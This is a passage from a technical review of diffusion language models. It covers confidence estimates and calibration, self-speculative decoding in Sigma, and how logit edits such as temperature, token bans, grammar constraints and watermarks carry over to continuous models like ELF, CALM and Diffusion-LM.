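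They blame the averaging in denoising, which mixes a rare word's vector with a common one's. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because every prediction in the two-token example is an average and 40% of runs still end in B. Their one-pass test would favour the more probable word even with a perfect network, since the average lies closer to that word's vector. The finished texts do contain too few rare words, but this more likely comes from the network's prediction errors building up over a run.

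GRAFT uses the mid-run probabilities to add rare words. It stops a run partway, finds rare words that have at least 8% probability but aren't the top choice, locks up to eight of them in place and restarts from the same noise. After four rounds, it completes a full run. This takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary sampling. Across three sizes of ELF and LangFlow, rare words appear at between 0.42 and 0.77 of the human rate without GRAFT, and at between 0.82 and 1.10 of it with GRAFT. The increase is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, since inserting rare words would raise their share even if some of them were wrong.

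### Confidence that orders the work

Mid-run confidence in diffusion models is mostly used to allocate computation. Continuous models normally denoise all positions at the same rate. The sampler in *Inverse-Confidence Sampling for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, presented by Rekesh, Rector-Brooks and Liu at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead divides each step's denoising among positions in inverse proportion to their confidence, so a position at 30% gets three times as much as one at 90%. This is meant to make informative words emerge early and anchor the rest. The method needs no retraining, and it substantially improved sample quality on two text collections, LM1B and OpenWebText, and on images of handwritten digits.

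Masked models usually fill in the tokens with the highest confidence first. *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) tested that rule on a hybrid model. The model first generates a latent, a set of continuous vectors that describes the whole text, and a masked diffusion decoder then fills in the tokens, guided by the latent. Choosing tokens by confidence gave usable text, but the entropy within each text fell from about 5.40 to 5.00, and similarity to human text, measured by MAUVE, dropped significantly. The same kind of masked model without a latent did far worse, repeating safe tokens such as "the" and full stops.

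The difference makes sense because, when almost everything is masked, a common word is the safest guess at any position. A model without a latent is therefore most confident about the least informative tokens. A latent gives the decoder rough information about the text's content before it fills in any words. Lemercier and colleagues ran this test on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and caution that the result may not hold for larger models, because confidence is a reliable guide for ordering tokens in larger discrete models.

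*Masked Diffusion Decoding as x-Prediction Flow* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies continuous decoding to the pretrained masked model LLaDA. Each token progresses gradually at a rate that depends on its confidence, and the decoder can still revise it. The method reached 97% of LLaDA's performance on HumanEval with a quarter of the decoding budget.

None of these results shows whether a confident token is correct. A rule that fills in the highest-confidence positions first depends only on how the confidences rank. Replacing confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 with their cubes, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.13, would produce the same text but change the calibration. Prioritizing either high-confidence or low-confidence tokens can improve output, which also suggests that a good ordering rule needn't reflect accuracy.

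Scores used to choose between given answers need similar caution. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) scores the options in multiple-choice tests by revealing each option's tokens in order of the model's confidence. This score picks the right option more often than a likelihood bound does, but the paper states that it is "not a likelihood estimate". It can rank the options, but it doesn't measure how probable each one is.

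### Sigma's autoregressive stream

Sigma can also generate text one token at a time. Its network has an autoregressive stream, which reads tokens from left to right, and a diffusion stream, which denoises vectors. The two streams share almost all their weights but have separate output layers. NVIDIA trained them together because the autoregressive loss made diffusion training more stable and improved the resulting model. The autoregressive stream produces token probabilities, which provide the kind of predictive confidence that the diffusion stream lacks.

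Yang and colleagues use both streams in a procedure called self-speculative decoding:

1. The diffusion stream drafts a block of 32 tokens in a single pass, starting from pure noise.
2. The autoregressive stream reads the whole draft in one pass and computes its own most likely token at every position.
3. The procedure keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, then adds one token from the autoregressive stream.
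4. The next round starts after that token.

Suppose the draft is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the autoregressive stream's most likely tokens match it up to "is" but continue with "Canberra". If each word is one token, this round produces six words in two passes of the network, whereas ordinary decoding would need six passes. The final text is exactly what the autoregressive stream would have generated alone by taking its most likely token each time. The check also computes each token's ordinary probability, so obtaining it takes no extra computation.

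The speed-up depends on how much of each draft the model accepts. With a distilled drafter that NVIDIA also trained for higher acceptance, the 3B model ran up to 3.18 times as fast as its own autoregressive decoding, and the 8B model up to 4.20 times. NVIDIA measured this on maths and coding questions, with one request at a time on one GPU. Busy servers might gain less, since they already process many requests in parallel.

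Continuous generation then affects only the speed, so guidance and score temperature can change how many draft tokens are accepted but not the answer. For Sigma, this lowers accuracy. On six maths and coding tests, the 8B base model averages 71.2% when the diffusion stream writes the text with 256 steps per block, and 67.5% in autoregressive mode. The gap is largest on HumanEval, at 65.1% against 56.1%. But the diffusion stream takes 256 passes for 32 tokens, eight times as many as autoregressive decoding, so anyone who wants both speed and token probabilities may well accept the lower score.

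A developer could instead generate the answer with the diffusion stream and use the autoregressive stream only to score it, in one additional pass. This keeps the diffusion stream's accuracy, but the score is the autoregressive stream's probability for the answer, not the diffusion stream's. If the diffusion stream produces "Canberra" in 95% of runs and the autoregressive stream assigns it a probability of 50%, the score is 50%. That might still be a useful warning, because disagreement between the streams could indicate an error, though Yang and colleagues use the scores only to check drafts. Scores from an instruction-tuned version would probably also be overconfident, since tuning causes overconfidence in other autoregressive models.

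### Training a confidence signal

Hybrids such as DiLaDiff keep a softmax over tokens in their decoder, but its probabilities are conditional on the latent. Lemercier and colleagues found that ten texts decoded from one latent resembled one another much more than they resembled texts from another latent. Lowering the decoder's temperature to 0.7 reduced the entropy of the texts only slightly, from 5.40 to 5.26. Much of the uncertainty about what to write must therefore lie in the choice of latent, where the decoder's softmax doesn't measure it.

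In principle, averaging the decoder's probabilities over several latents can recover confidence. If the decoder gives A a probability of 0.99 for six latents and 0.01 for four, the average is about 0.6. When the decoder is this certain about each latent, averaging is no better than counting how many latents produce each answer. Averaging helps more when the decoder is less certain.

Another approach is to improve the per-step softmax through training. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* does this with a method called TIBF. With "cup" at 0, "glass" at 0.5 and "mug" at 1, an even split between "cup" and "mug" has zero squared error on vectors even when the true word is "glass". TIBF applies a squared error to the probabilities instead:

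loss = ½ Σ_v (p_v − y_v)²

where y_v is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Certainty about "glass" now has a loss of 0, and the even split has a loss of 0.75. This is the Brier score again, applied to single tokens during training, whereas BrierLM uses samples to evaluate a finished model. The expected loss is lowest when p equals the true distribution given the noisy state, so TIBF rewards calibrated probabilities. Cross-entropy has the same optimum, however, and both leave the probabilities conditional on the state, so a perfectly trained TIBF model would still be almost certain of every token by the end of a run.

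The experiments start from the same LangFlow model and continue training with each loss for about 614 million tokens. On OpenWebText, TIBF reaches a generative perplexity of 34.9, compared with 43.7 for squared error on vectors and 53.6 for cross-entropy with the same frozen embeddings. But on human text, TIBF has a worse perplexity than cross-entropy (41.6 compared with 38.4), estimated with the corrected treatment of self-conditioning. Since generative perplexity can improve just because a model's output becomes less varied, these results give little reason to trust TIBF's probabilities more than LangFlow's.

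The most promising option is probably an output trained to predict whether the answer is correct. In GrACE, Zhang and colleagues add a special confidence token to the end of each answer, and the probability the model gives that token is its confidence. They train a simple linear classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then group training answers with similar classifier scores and fine-tune the model to output each group's accuracy as its confidence. If 70% of the answers in a group are correct, the target for every answer in it is 0.7.

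This worked well on three autoregressive models and two question sets. In all six comparisons, ECE was between 5% and 8%, compared with 13% to 25% for the probability of the whole answer. AUROC was also higher in all six. The largest gain was for Llama 2 7B on science questions, where AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.88.

The method needs labelled answers and access to internal vectors, both of which are available for a continuous model. It doesn't need token probabilities. ELF doesn't write from left to right, so a developer would have to replace the final confidence token, perhaps with a small output layer that reads the vectors at all positions in the decoding pass. *CALIBER (2026)*, which trains autoregressive models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, explains that the position of a confidence output determines what information the estimate can use. An output that reads only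 the prompt could estimate whether the model is likely to succeed, but one that judges a particular answer has to read that answer.

A trained confidence score can also make repeated sampling more efficient. Zhang and colleagues weight each sampled answer's vote by its confidence, so two answers of "B" at 0.9 and 0.8 beat three answers of "A" at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Another version stops sampling as soon as one answer's confidence exceeds a threshold. For a continuous model, stopping early would save full denoising runs on easy questions.

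### The missing calibration test

No one appears to have published a test of whether a continuous language model's confidence in its own answers matches how often they are correct. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *DSL-LLaDA*. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct for 1,000 more steps with Gaussian noise on the embeddings in place of masks, and the adapted model can generate by continuous denoising. To check calibration, they masked part of each passage in a set of human-written texts, had the model predict the missing tokens in one pass, and compared its probabilities with its accuracy. They ran the same test on a control model that had the same additional training but with ordinary masks.

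| Share of tokens masked | LLaDA, ECE | DSL-LLaDA, ECE | Control with ordinary masks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

DSL-LLaDA is better calibrated than the original, but the control does as well or better at every masking level, so the improvement can't be attributed to the continuous noise. The test also doesn't use the continuous sampler. It measures how well the model fills gaps in human-written text, given mostly correct context, which is probably easier than judging its own answers.

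The data for a better test may already exist. Yang and colleagues ran Sigma's diffusion-mode benchmarks with ten random seeds, which produced ten answers to every GSM8K question, and the correct answers are public. Researchers could group the ten answers to each question by their final number and compare agreement with accuracy. This would give a first calibration curve for a large continuous model without generating any new answers.

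## What happens to the controls that work by editing logits?

Developers use token probabilities to control a model's output as well as to estimate its confidence. They raise or lower logits, and the model picks a token from the edited distribution. This works well only if the model computes the logits before it settles on its words, and some continuous models compute them afterwards.

### Common edits, with four tokens

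This example reuses the prompt "She poured the coffee into the", with a vocabulary of "cup", "mug", "sink" and "vase" and logits of 4, 3, 2 and 0. The table gives each token's probability in percent.

| Control | Edit to the logits | cup | mug | sink | vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65.7 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Divide all by 0.5 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 | under 0.1 |
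| Temperature 2 | Divide all by 2 | 47.4 | 28.7 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | Remove all but the top two | 73.1 | 26.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | Remove "vase" | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Token bias | Add 2 to "mug" | 25.8 | 70.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Banned word | Remove "cup" | 0 | 70.5 | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| Grammar mask | Remove all but "sink" and "vase" | 0 | 0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Watermark | Add 1 to "mug" and "vase" | 45.8 | 45.8 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

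Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that top-p has an advantage over top-k because a fixed k lets in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and cuts off good options when it is flat.

Adding a bias of b to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of 2 on "mug" makes its odds 7.4 times as high. A ban is a bias of minus infinity. A grammar mask bans every token that can't come next in a valid text, so the banned tokens change as the text grows.

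A statistical watermark makes generated text detectable. In the usual scheme, which *LR-DWM* (2026) summarises, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the generator boosts the green ones. If "mug" and "vase" are green, the boost in the table raises their combined share from 25% to 48%. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and g of a text's N tokens are green, the test statistic is

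z = (g − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has z = 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

### A banned owl in five designs

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that temperature, top-k and top-p all change the distribution before the model selects a token. In an autoregressive model, every later token depends on that selection. Suppose a user bans "owl" and the model has written "Ana adopted an". It might pick "iguana" and continue with "and it slept under a lamp all night". But the ban can't change earlier words. The model may have written "an" because "owl" was the likely next word, and it must now choose another animal that fits after "an".

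A discrete diffusion model also computes logits before it fixes a token. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) gives the ordinary temperature formula, applied to each position separately at each step. But a ban on a token isn't an input to the network, so it affects other positions only through the tokens already filled in. Suppose "owl" is banned. If the model fills in "hooted" while "owl" is still its top prediction for a masked position, it then has to fill that position with another animal that hoots.

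In a continuous model with a softmax at every step, such as LangFlow, banning a word can change the average embedding that the vectors move towards. If "cup", "glass" and "mug" have embeddings of 0, 0.5 and 1 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.35. Banning "cup" rescales the other two probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75, which moves the average to 0.875. At the next step the network reads the shifted vector and can adapt the other positions to it. The developer also has to ban the word at the final readout, because permitted embeddings can average to a forbidden one. If "glass" is banned instead, for example, "cup" and "mug" with equal probabilities still average to 0.5, the embedding of "glass".

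Temperature is less accurate in this design. In the two-token example, where A has a probability of 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 should raise A to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%. Dividing the logits by 0.5 at every step doubles both terms of A's log-odds, the one from the prompt and the one from the noisy vector. With a perfect network, very small steps and no noise after the start, the model then outputs A in 64% of runs. The result is below 69% because the doubled second term pushes each run harder towards the token that its starting noise already favoured. No one appears to have published a test of per-step bans or biases in LangFlow or Sigma.

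Temperature, top-k and top-p have no effect in ELF, because the model always picks the token with the highest logit and these controls don't change which token that is. A logit bias has no effect until it exceeds the margin between the top two logits, and then the model picks a different token. Most of ELF's margins are so large that a bias would have to multiply a token's odds by thousands to change the output.

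Banning a token when ELF decodes its finished vectors does change the text, but too late for the rest of the sentence to be adjusted. Suppose the vectors encode "Ana adopted an owl, and it hooted at her all night", "owl" is banned, and the runner-up is "cat". The output becomes "Ana adopted an cat, and it hooted at her all night". ELF's decoding pass reads every vector, so the runner-up could instead be "eagle", which at least fits "an". It could also be "owls", because the decoder doesn't learn to rank acceptable substitutes. The sentence keeps "hooted" whichever of these words replaces "owl".

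A late ban is more dangerous when the result still reads well. If a developer bans "Paris" and the vectors encode "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of France", the decoder might replace "Paris" with the next most likely token, such as "Lyon". The sentence would still be fluent, but it would be wrong about both where the tower is and which city is the capital.

In ELF, the exact substitute for banning a word is to rerun the model with new noise until the word doesn't appear. This samples from the model's distribution over texts without that word. It takes 1.25 runs on average if the word appears in 20% of runs, and 20 if it appears in 95%.

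CALM limits the damage to one chunk, because its decoded tokens become the input for the next chunk. A ban inside the decoder might turn the four tokens "an owl, and" into "an cat, and", but the model can then continue with "it purred". Drawing a new vector whenever the chunk contains "owl" also avoids the wrong article. This takes much less compute than rerunning ELF, because only CALM's small generative head and decoder have to run again.

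### Sampling temperature in discrete diffusion

Raising the temperature does extra harm in a discrete diffusion model that fills several positions at once, because tokens drawn independently can clash. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, tested two masked models on function calling, where the model must write a correctly formatted command for software. On real user requests in JSON format, Dream-7B got 63.9% right when it always took the most likely token and 22.3% at temperature 1. Most of the loss came from formatting, since the share of outputs in the required format fell from 86.7% to 31.2%. LLaDA-8B lost only three percentage points of accuracy, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

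Truncation also changes how models compare. *Beyond Masks* (2026) applied top-p sampling with p = 0.9 to its discrete diffusion model, and both generative perplexity and the diversity of the text fell. Dieleman warns in *Continuous diffusion language models* that such settings can make one model look better than another when the two differ only in how they balance quality and diversity. To avoid this, *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* tunes the temperature separately for each method so that their samples have the same entropy.

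Developers can also build these controls into a distilled model. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) trains a fast discrete model to imitate a slower one whose logits already include the temperature or top-p edit. For top-p, setting the removed logits to a very large negative number made training diverge, while lowering them by a moderate constant worked. Users get the sharper output in fewer steps, but the developer must choose the setting during training.

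### Grammar constraints when several tokens arrive at once

Text is easiest to check against a grammar from left to right. At each step, a parser lists the tokens that could still lead to valid text, and the mask removes the rest. A model that fills several positions at once can't rely on this method. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so "." is allowed in either position, but two independent draws can produce "..".

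Their solution uses a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which token leads from one state to another. A text is valid if its tokens lead from the starting state to an accepting one. Suppose "1" and "." each have a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The algorithm works backwards to calculate the probability of a valid ending after each first character. After "1", both second characters are valid, so "1" has a weight of 0.5 × 1. After ".", only "1" is valid, so "." has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5. The algorithm therefore picks "1" first with probability 2/3. The three valid strings "11", "1." and ".1" end up equally likely, just as they would if one drew pairs and discarded every "..".

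The algorithm repeats this at each denoising step, keeps some tokens and masks the others again. Every output satisfies the constraint. Dream's accuracy on the function calls rose from 63.9% to 71.5%, and from 22.3% to 69.0% at temperature 1. Processing the positions in sequence more than doubled the running time, but a version that splits the text into halves and processes them in parallel added only 4%.

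The edited probabilities also give a better order for filling positions. On another set of function calls, written in Python, LLaDA scored 60.1% without constraints. It scored 58.7% when the algorithm enforced the format but ordered positions by the model's confidence before the constraint was applied, and 71.4% when it ordered them by confidence after. A model can be confident in a token that the format rules out, so filtering tokens without updating the confidence can result in a poor order.

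Programming languages need a context-free grammar because they allow brackets nested to any depth, which finite automata can't describe. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, were the first to enforce such a grammar in a diffusion model. Each time the model proposes a token, their method checks whether any valid text contains that token and all the existing ones in the right order, and rejects the token if none does. After 100 rejections, the method stops using the model's proposals and inserts a random valid completion.

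On C++ problems, 13.3% of LLaDA's unconstrained programs were syntactically valid. Rejection raised this to 36.1%, and adding random completions raised it to 99.7%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, from 3.8% to 5.0% and then to 5.3%. A high rate of valid syntax is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote useful programs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, found that this check wrongly assumes a gap can hold any number of tokens. Suppose the canvas reads "for (", then one masked position, then a proposed ")". A C for loop needs two semicolons between the brackets, and they won't fit in one position. The check accepts the closing bracket anyway, and the model can never finish the program.

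Their method, LAVE, fills the gaps with ten sampled guesses from the model's current distributions and accepts the proposed token only if a parser can extend at least one of the results. On text known to be completable, ten guesses were enough about 98% of the time for Dream and 97% for LLaDA. With LAVE, the share of LLaDA's C++ programs that were valid rose from 74.2% to 90.9%, compared with 86.1% for Mündler and colleagues' method, and the share that passed their tests rose from 16.3% to 19.5%. The baselines are higher than in the earlier study, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues used 128 denoising steps instead of 32.

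### Grammar constraints on continuous vectors

All of these methods decide which tokens to keep during generation, which a continuous model doesn't do. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) introduces Diffinity, a method for Plaid, the continuous model from 2023. Plaid computes token probabilities from its noisy vectors at every step but produces text only at the end. Diffinity uses those probabilities to work out how likely the current state is to decode to valid text, then adjusts all the vectors to make that more likely.

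For example, suppose the only valid outputs are "cat" and "cut", and each letter is a token. The current probabilities are 0.7 for "c" in the first position, 0.3 for "a" and 0.5 for "u" in the second, and 0.5 for "t" in the third. The probability of a valid word is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. Raising "t" to 0.6 would increase it to 0.336. An automaton allows the same calculation for long patterns, and calculus then gives the direction in which to move the vectors. The denoising step becomes

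x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) + γσ_t² ∇ log P(valid | x_t) + σ_t ε

where μ is the model's ordinary prediction for the next state, σ_t is the size of the noise, ε is random noise and γ sets the strength of the nudge. The automaton has to accept every way of splitting a valid text into tokens. If it accepted "ca" followed by "t" but not "c" followed by "at", it would underestimate the probability of "cat".

Kim and colleagues tested 180 patterns on texts of 64 tokens. Diffinity satisfied 68.4% of the JSON constraints and 92.9% of the natural-language ones, such as a requirement that a given word appear. Plaid's built-in guidance can only raise the probability of particular tokens. It reached 59.4% on the simpler language patterns it can express, while Diffinity exceeded 92% on each type of these patterns.

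Diffinity makes valid text more likely but does not guarantee it. Retrying helps, but for 8.6% of the JSON patterns, none of the first ten samples was valid. In one timing test, Diffinity took 73.6 seconds per sample, compared with 33.3 for Plaid alone.

Hard masks also have problems. GPT-2 Large with a standard mask satisfied 77.0% of the JSON constraints but only 20.5% of the language constraints. If the second word had to be "cat" and the model assigned "cat" a low probability, it kept adding letters to the first word until it reached the length limit. LLaDA with DINGO, an earlier automaton method for masked models, satisfied nearly all the language patterns, but its perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.9 to 222.8. Diffinity left Plaid's perplexity about the same, but the fluency score Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Plaid's output fell from 46.0 to 35.8 out of 100.

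| Method | States it was tested on | Type of constraint | Share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | Discrete, masked | Context-free grammar | 99–100%, with random completions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discrete, masked | Context-free grammar | 91–97% on C++, 99–100% on JSON |
| Dang and Ermon | Discrete, masked | Finite automaton | 100% |
| Kim and colleagues | Continuous | Finite automaton | 68% on JSON, 93% on language patterns |

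The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

ELF has no softmax during denoising, so using Diffinity with it would mean running the decoder at every step. A developer could instead apply Dang and Ermon's algorithm to ELF's last softmax, which also gives a separate distribution for each position. The output would always be valid, but this is another late edit. If ELF's vectors encode a JSON record with a missing comma, there may be no free position for it, and the algorithm would then have to overwrite part of the data.

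### Watermarks

The usual watermark needs the preceding tokens to determine which tokens are green, but a masked model may choose a word while the one before it is still blank. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the first study of this problem, treats watermarking as an optimisation over the model's token distributions. According to *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), that scheme maximises the expected number of green tokens. Suppose the blank is "hot" with probability 0.7 and "cold" with probability 0.3, and "mug" is green only after "hot". Then "mug" has a 70% chance of being green, and the scheme can favour it accordingly. It can also favour "hot" over "cold" if more of the likely next words are green after "hot".

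Later methods change what the watermark depends on. *DenMark* (2026) divides the text into units of several tokens and has a masked model complete each unit in several ways. It then chooses between the completions by their meaning, as measured by a text encoder. Like *DenMark*, *dgMARK* (2026) and *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) work on discrete states. None of these papers tests a watermark on a continuous language model.

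Applying the ordinary watermark unchanged at ELF's last readout would fail. If it adds 2 to every green logit, it can change a token only where the margin is below 2. By Du and Ma's counts, that is 1.6% of positions, or about 16 in a text of 1,024 tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, about half of those 16 tokens are green already, so at most about 8 can switch. The standard deviation of the green count in unwatermarked text is also 16, so z rises by at most about 8/16 = 0.5, which is undetectable. A boost of 10 would be detectable, but it would replace many words that the vectors had clearly determined.

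Another approach comes from image generators. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) steers an image model's continuous vectors during denoising so that a trained detector finds a hidden message in the finished picture. Pixels can carry the message in changes too small to see. In text, the final argmax discards any change too small to alter a token, so the steering would have to change the wording.

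### Temperature for a model that can only draw samples

Shao and colleagues found a way to sample from CALM at temperature T using only ordinary draws. The method treats each decoded chunk of K tokens as a single outcome x with unknown probability P(x), and the goal is to produce x with probability proportional to P(x)^(1/T).

For T = 1/n, the method draws n chunks and accepts the result only if all of them are identical. Otherwise it starts again. The chance of drawing x every time is P(x)ⁿ, which is the required weight.

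Suppose A has a probability of 0.6, B has a probability of 0.4, and T = 0.5. Two draws are both A with probability 0.36 and both B with probability 0.16. Among accepted pairs, A's share is 0.36/0.52 = 69%. Since 52% of pairs match, the method needs 2/0.52, or about 3.8, draws on average.

The number of draws needed rises steeply when there are many plausible chunks. With 1,000 equally likely chunks, two draws match once in 1,000 attempts on average, so each accepted chunk takes 2,000 draws. In this case the extra draws also have no effect on the output distribution, because temperature doesn't change a uniform distribution.

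If 1/T isn't a whole number, the method splits it into a whole part n and a fraction α. For T = 2/3, 1/T is 1.5, so n = 1 and α = 0.5. The matching stage, here a single draw, produces a candidate x. The method then has to accept x with probability P(x)^α without knowing P(x), which it does as follows:

1. Set a counter i to 1.
2. Draw a new chunk. If it matches the candidate, accept the candidate and stop.
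3. If it doesn't match, reject the candidate with probability α/i and restart the whole procedure.
4. If the candidate survives, add 1 to i and go back to line 2.

Suppose the candidate is A. The first new draw matches it with probability 0.6. If it doesn't match, A is kept half the time and compared with another draw, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 to A's acceptance probability. The next round adds 0.036, and the total approaches 0.775, the square root of 0.6. B's acceptance probability is the square root of 0.4, or 0.632. Multiplying each acceptance probability by the chance of drawing that candidate gives weights of 0.6^1.5 and 0.4^1.5, so A's share is 65%.

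Shao and colleagues prove that the average number of draws is

(n + Σ P(x)^(1/T − 1)) / Σ P(x)^(1/T)

where the sum in the numerator applies only if α is above zero. For A and B at T = 2/3, this gives about 3.4. But it also shows that temperatures just below 1 can be very expensive. With 1,000 equally likely chunks, T = 0.99 takes about 1,000 draws, while T = 1 takes a single ordinary draw. The method doesn't cover temperatures above 1, so it can't make CALM's output more varied.

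### The batch approximation

For practical use, Shao and colleagues draw one batch of N chunks and, for T = 1/n, count the groups of n matching chunks within it. In their example, T = 0.5, so the algorithm counts pairs, and the ten draws are A, C, A, D, B, E, A, F, B and G. The three As form three different pairs and the two Bs form one, so the algorithm outputs A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If no chunk appears n times, it looks for groups of n − 1, and so on down to single draws, so it always produces an output.

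The result is biased for any finite batch, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and T = 0.5, a batch of two gives A a share of 60%, so the temperature has no effect. A batch of three gives 65% and a batch of ten gives 67%, and the share approaches the correct 69% as the batch grows.

In practice, the batch size matters more than the stated temperature. Shao and colleagues compared CALM with an ordinary autoregressive model that had nearly the same BrierLM score, measuring how often a sample matched the real text and how often two samples matched each other. With CALM's temperature fixed at 1/3, raising the batch size from 1 to 1,000 produced almost the same trade-off as lowering the ordinary model's temperature from 1 to 0.4. A batch size of 100 had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 in the ordinary model,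 and a batch size of 200 about the same as 0.5. Setting CALM's temperature to 1/3 therefore sharpens the output less than the same setting would in an ordinary model, so it makes more sense to tune the batch size by its effect on the output.

The extra draws cancel much of CALM's savings in computation. The generative head contains about 10% of the model's parameters, so 100 draws take roughly as much arithmetic as ten passes through the whole model, plus the decoding. Because CALM produces four tokens per chunk, this is at least two and a half passes per token, compared with one for an ordinary model of the same size. The draws can run in parallel, so the delay should increase less than the amount of arithmetic. Shao and colleagues propose looking for methods that need less computation, such as scaling the random numbers that the head receives.

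### Temperature on chunks and on tokens

Even the exact algorithm doesn't reproduce ordinary temperature, because it sharpens the distribution over whole chunks instead of over each token. Suppose a chunk has two tokens. The first is "The" with probability 0.6 or "Yes" with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely words can follow "The", while a full stop always follows "Yes". Each chunk that starts with "The" therefore has probability 0.06, while the "Yes" chunk has probability 0.4. Lowering the temperature makes "Yes" more likely under the exact algorithm, but ordinary temperature makes "The" more likely.

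At T = 0.5, an ordinary model sharpens the first choice to 69% for "The" and 31% for "Yes". The second choice doesn't change, because its options are equally likely. In CALM, each of the ten chunks that begin with "The" has a probability of 0.06, and "Yes." has 0.4. Squaring these probabilities gives the ten chunks a total weight of 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 and "Yes." a weight of 0.16. "Yes." now has 82% of the total weight, so lowering the temperature has reversed which opening is more likely.

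Chunk temperature therefore favours openings with few likely continuations, and longer chunks probably strengthen the effect. For a yes-or-no question, this could suppress an answer that the model can word in many different ways, even if that answer is more likely overall.

The algorithm needs only a way to draw samples, so it would also work for ELF when the answer is a single word. If ELF is run twice and the answer is kept only when both runs agree, the kept answers are distributed exactly as if they were sampled at T = 0.5. For a text of 1,024 tokens, two runs would almost never agree, so the batch version would fall back to an ordinary draw.

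## Can guidance in embedding space replace logit edits?

A logit edit needs a list of candidate tokens, which ELF computes only at the end of denoising. Guidance changes the vectors during denoising, so later steps can still adjust the rest of the text to fit the change. It can do much of what temperature does in an ordinary model, and it can steer towards properties that a list of tokens can't express, such as a sentence's grammatical structure. Guidance can't guarantee that a particular word will appear or be left out.

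### Steering with a classifier

Control of this kind was the main purpose of Diffusion-LM, back in 2022. Suppose a user wants a restaurant review that mentions Japanese food. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | property) ∝ p(text) · p(property | text)

A language model supplies the first factor and a classifier supplies the second. Li and colleagues apply the rule to the noisy vectors at each denoising step. They train a classifier to predict the property from noisy vectors, then adjust the next state x_(t−1) to increase

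λ · log p(x_(t−1) | x_t) + log p(property | x_(t−1))

The term with λ is high when the new vectors stay close to where ordinary denoising would put them, which keeps the text fluent. The other term is high when the classifier gives the property a high probability. For example, suppose a vector is a single number, ordinary denoising would draw it from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier's log-probability rises by 2 per unit. The number that maximizes the sum is then 2 if λ = 1 and 0.5 if λ = 4. Li and colleagues make three such gradient adjustments per denoising step. To save time, they also cut the number of denoising steps from 2,000 to 200.

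The tests used a model with 80 million parameters, trained on 50,000 restaurant reviews. Each task had 200 targets, with 50 texts per target. FUDGE is the most informative baseline because it edits logits. Before each token, a classifier estimates whether the text can still end up with the target property, and FUDGE reweights the candidate tokens accordingly. The table gives success rates in percent and includes GPT-2 models fine-tuned separately for each task.

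| Requested property | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given fact, such as the type of food | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| A given sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| A given parse tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| A given type of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| A given length, within two words | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

FUDGE does worst on structure because it can't go back. Once the text contains one wrong phrase, its classifier gives every continuation a low score and no longer helps. Diffusion-LM can adjust the whole sentence. In one case it wrote "family friendly Indian food", one word too long for the requested parse tree, and dropped a conjunction so that the later phrases still matched. PPLM, an older method that moves an autoregressive model's internal vectors along a classifier's gradient, included the requested fact only 9.9%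 of the time, so gradients alone don't explain Diffusion-LM's advantage.

Developers can combine properties by adding the classifiers' gradients. When Li and colleagues asked for both a fact and a parse tree, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8% on the fact and 74.8% on the tree, against 61.7% and 15.4% for FUDGE. Its fluency score under a fine-tuned GPT-2 (lower is better) worsened from 3.71 with the parse tree alone to 5.92 with both.

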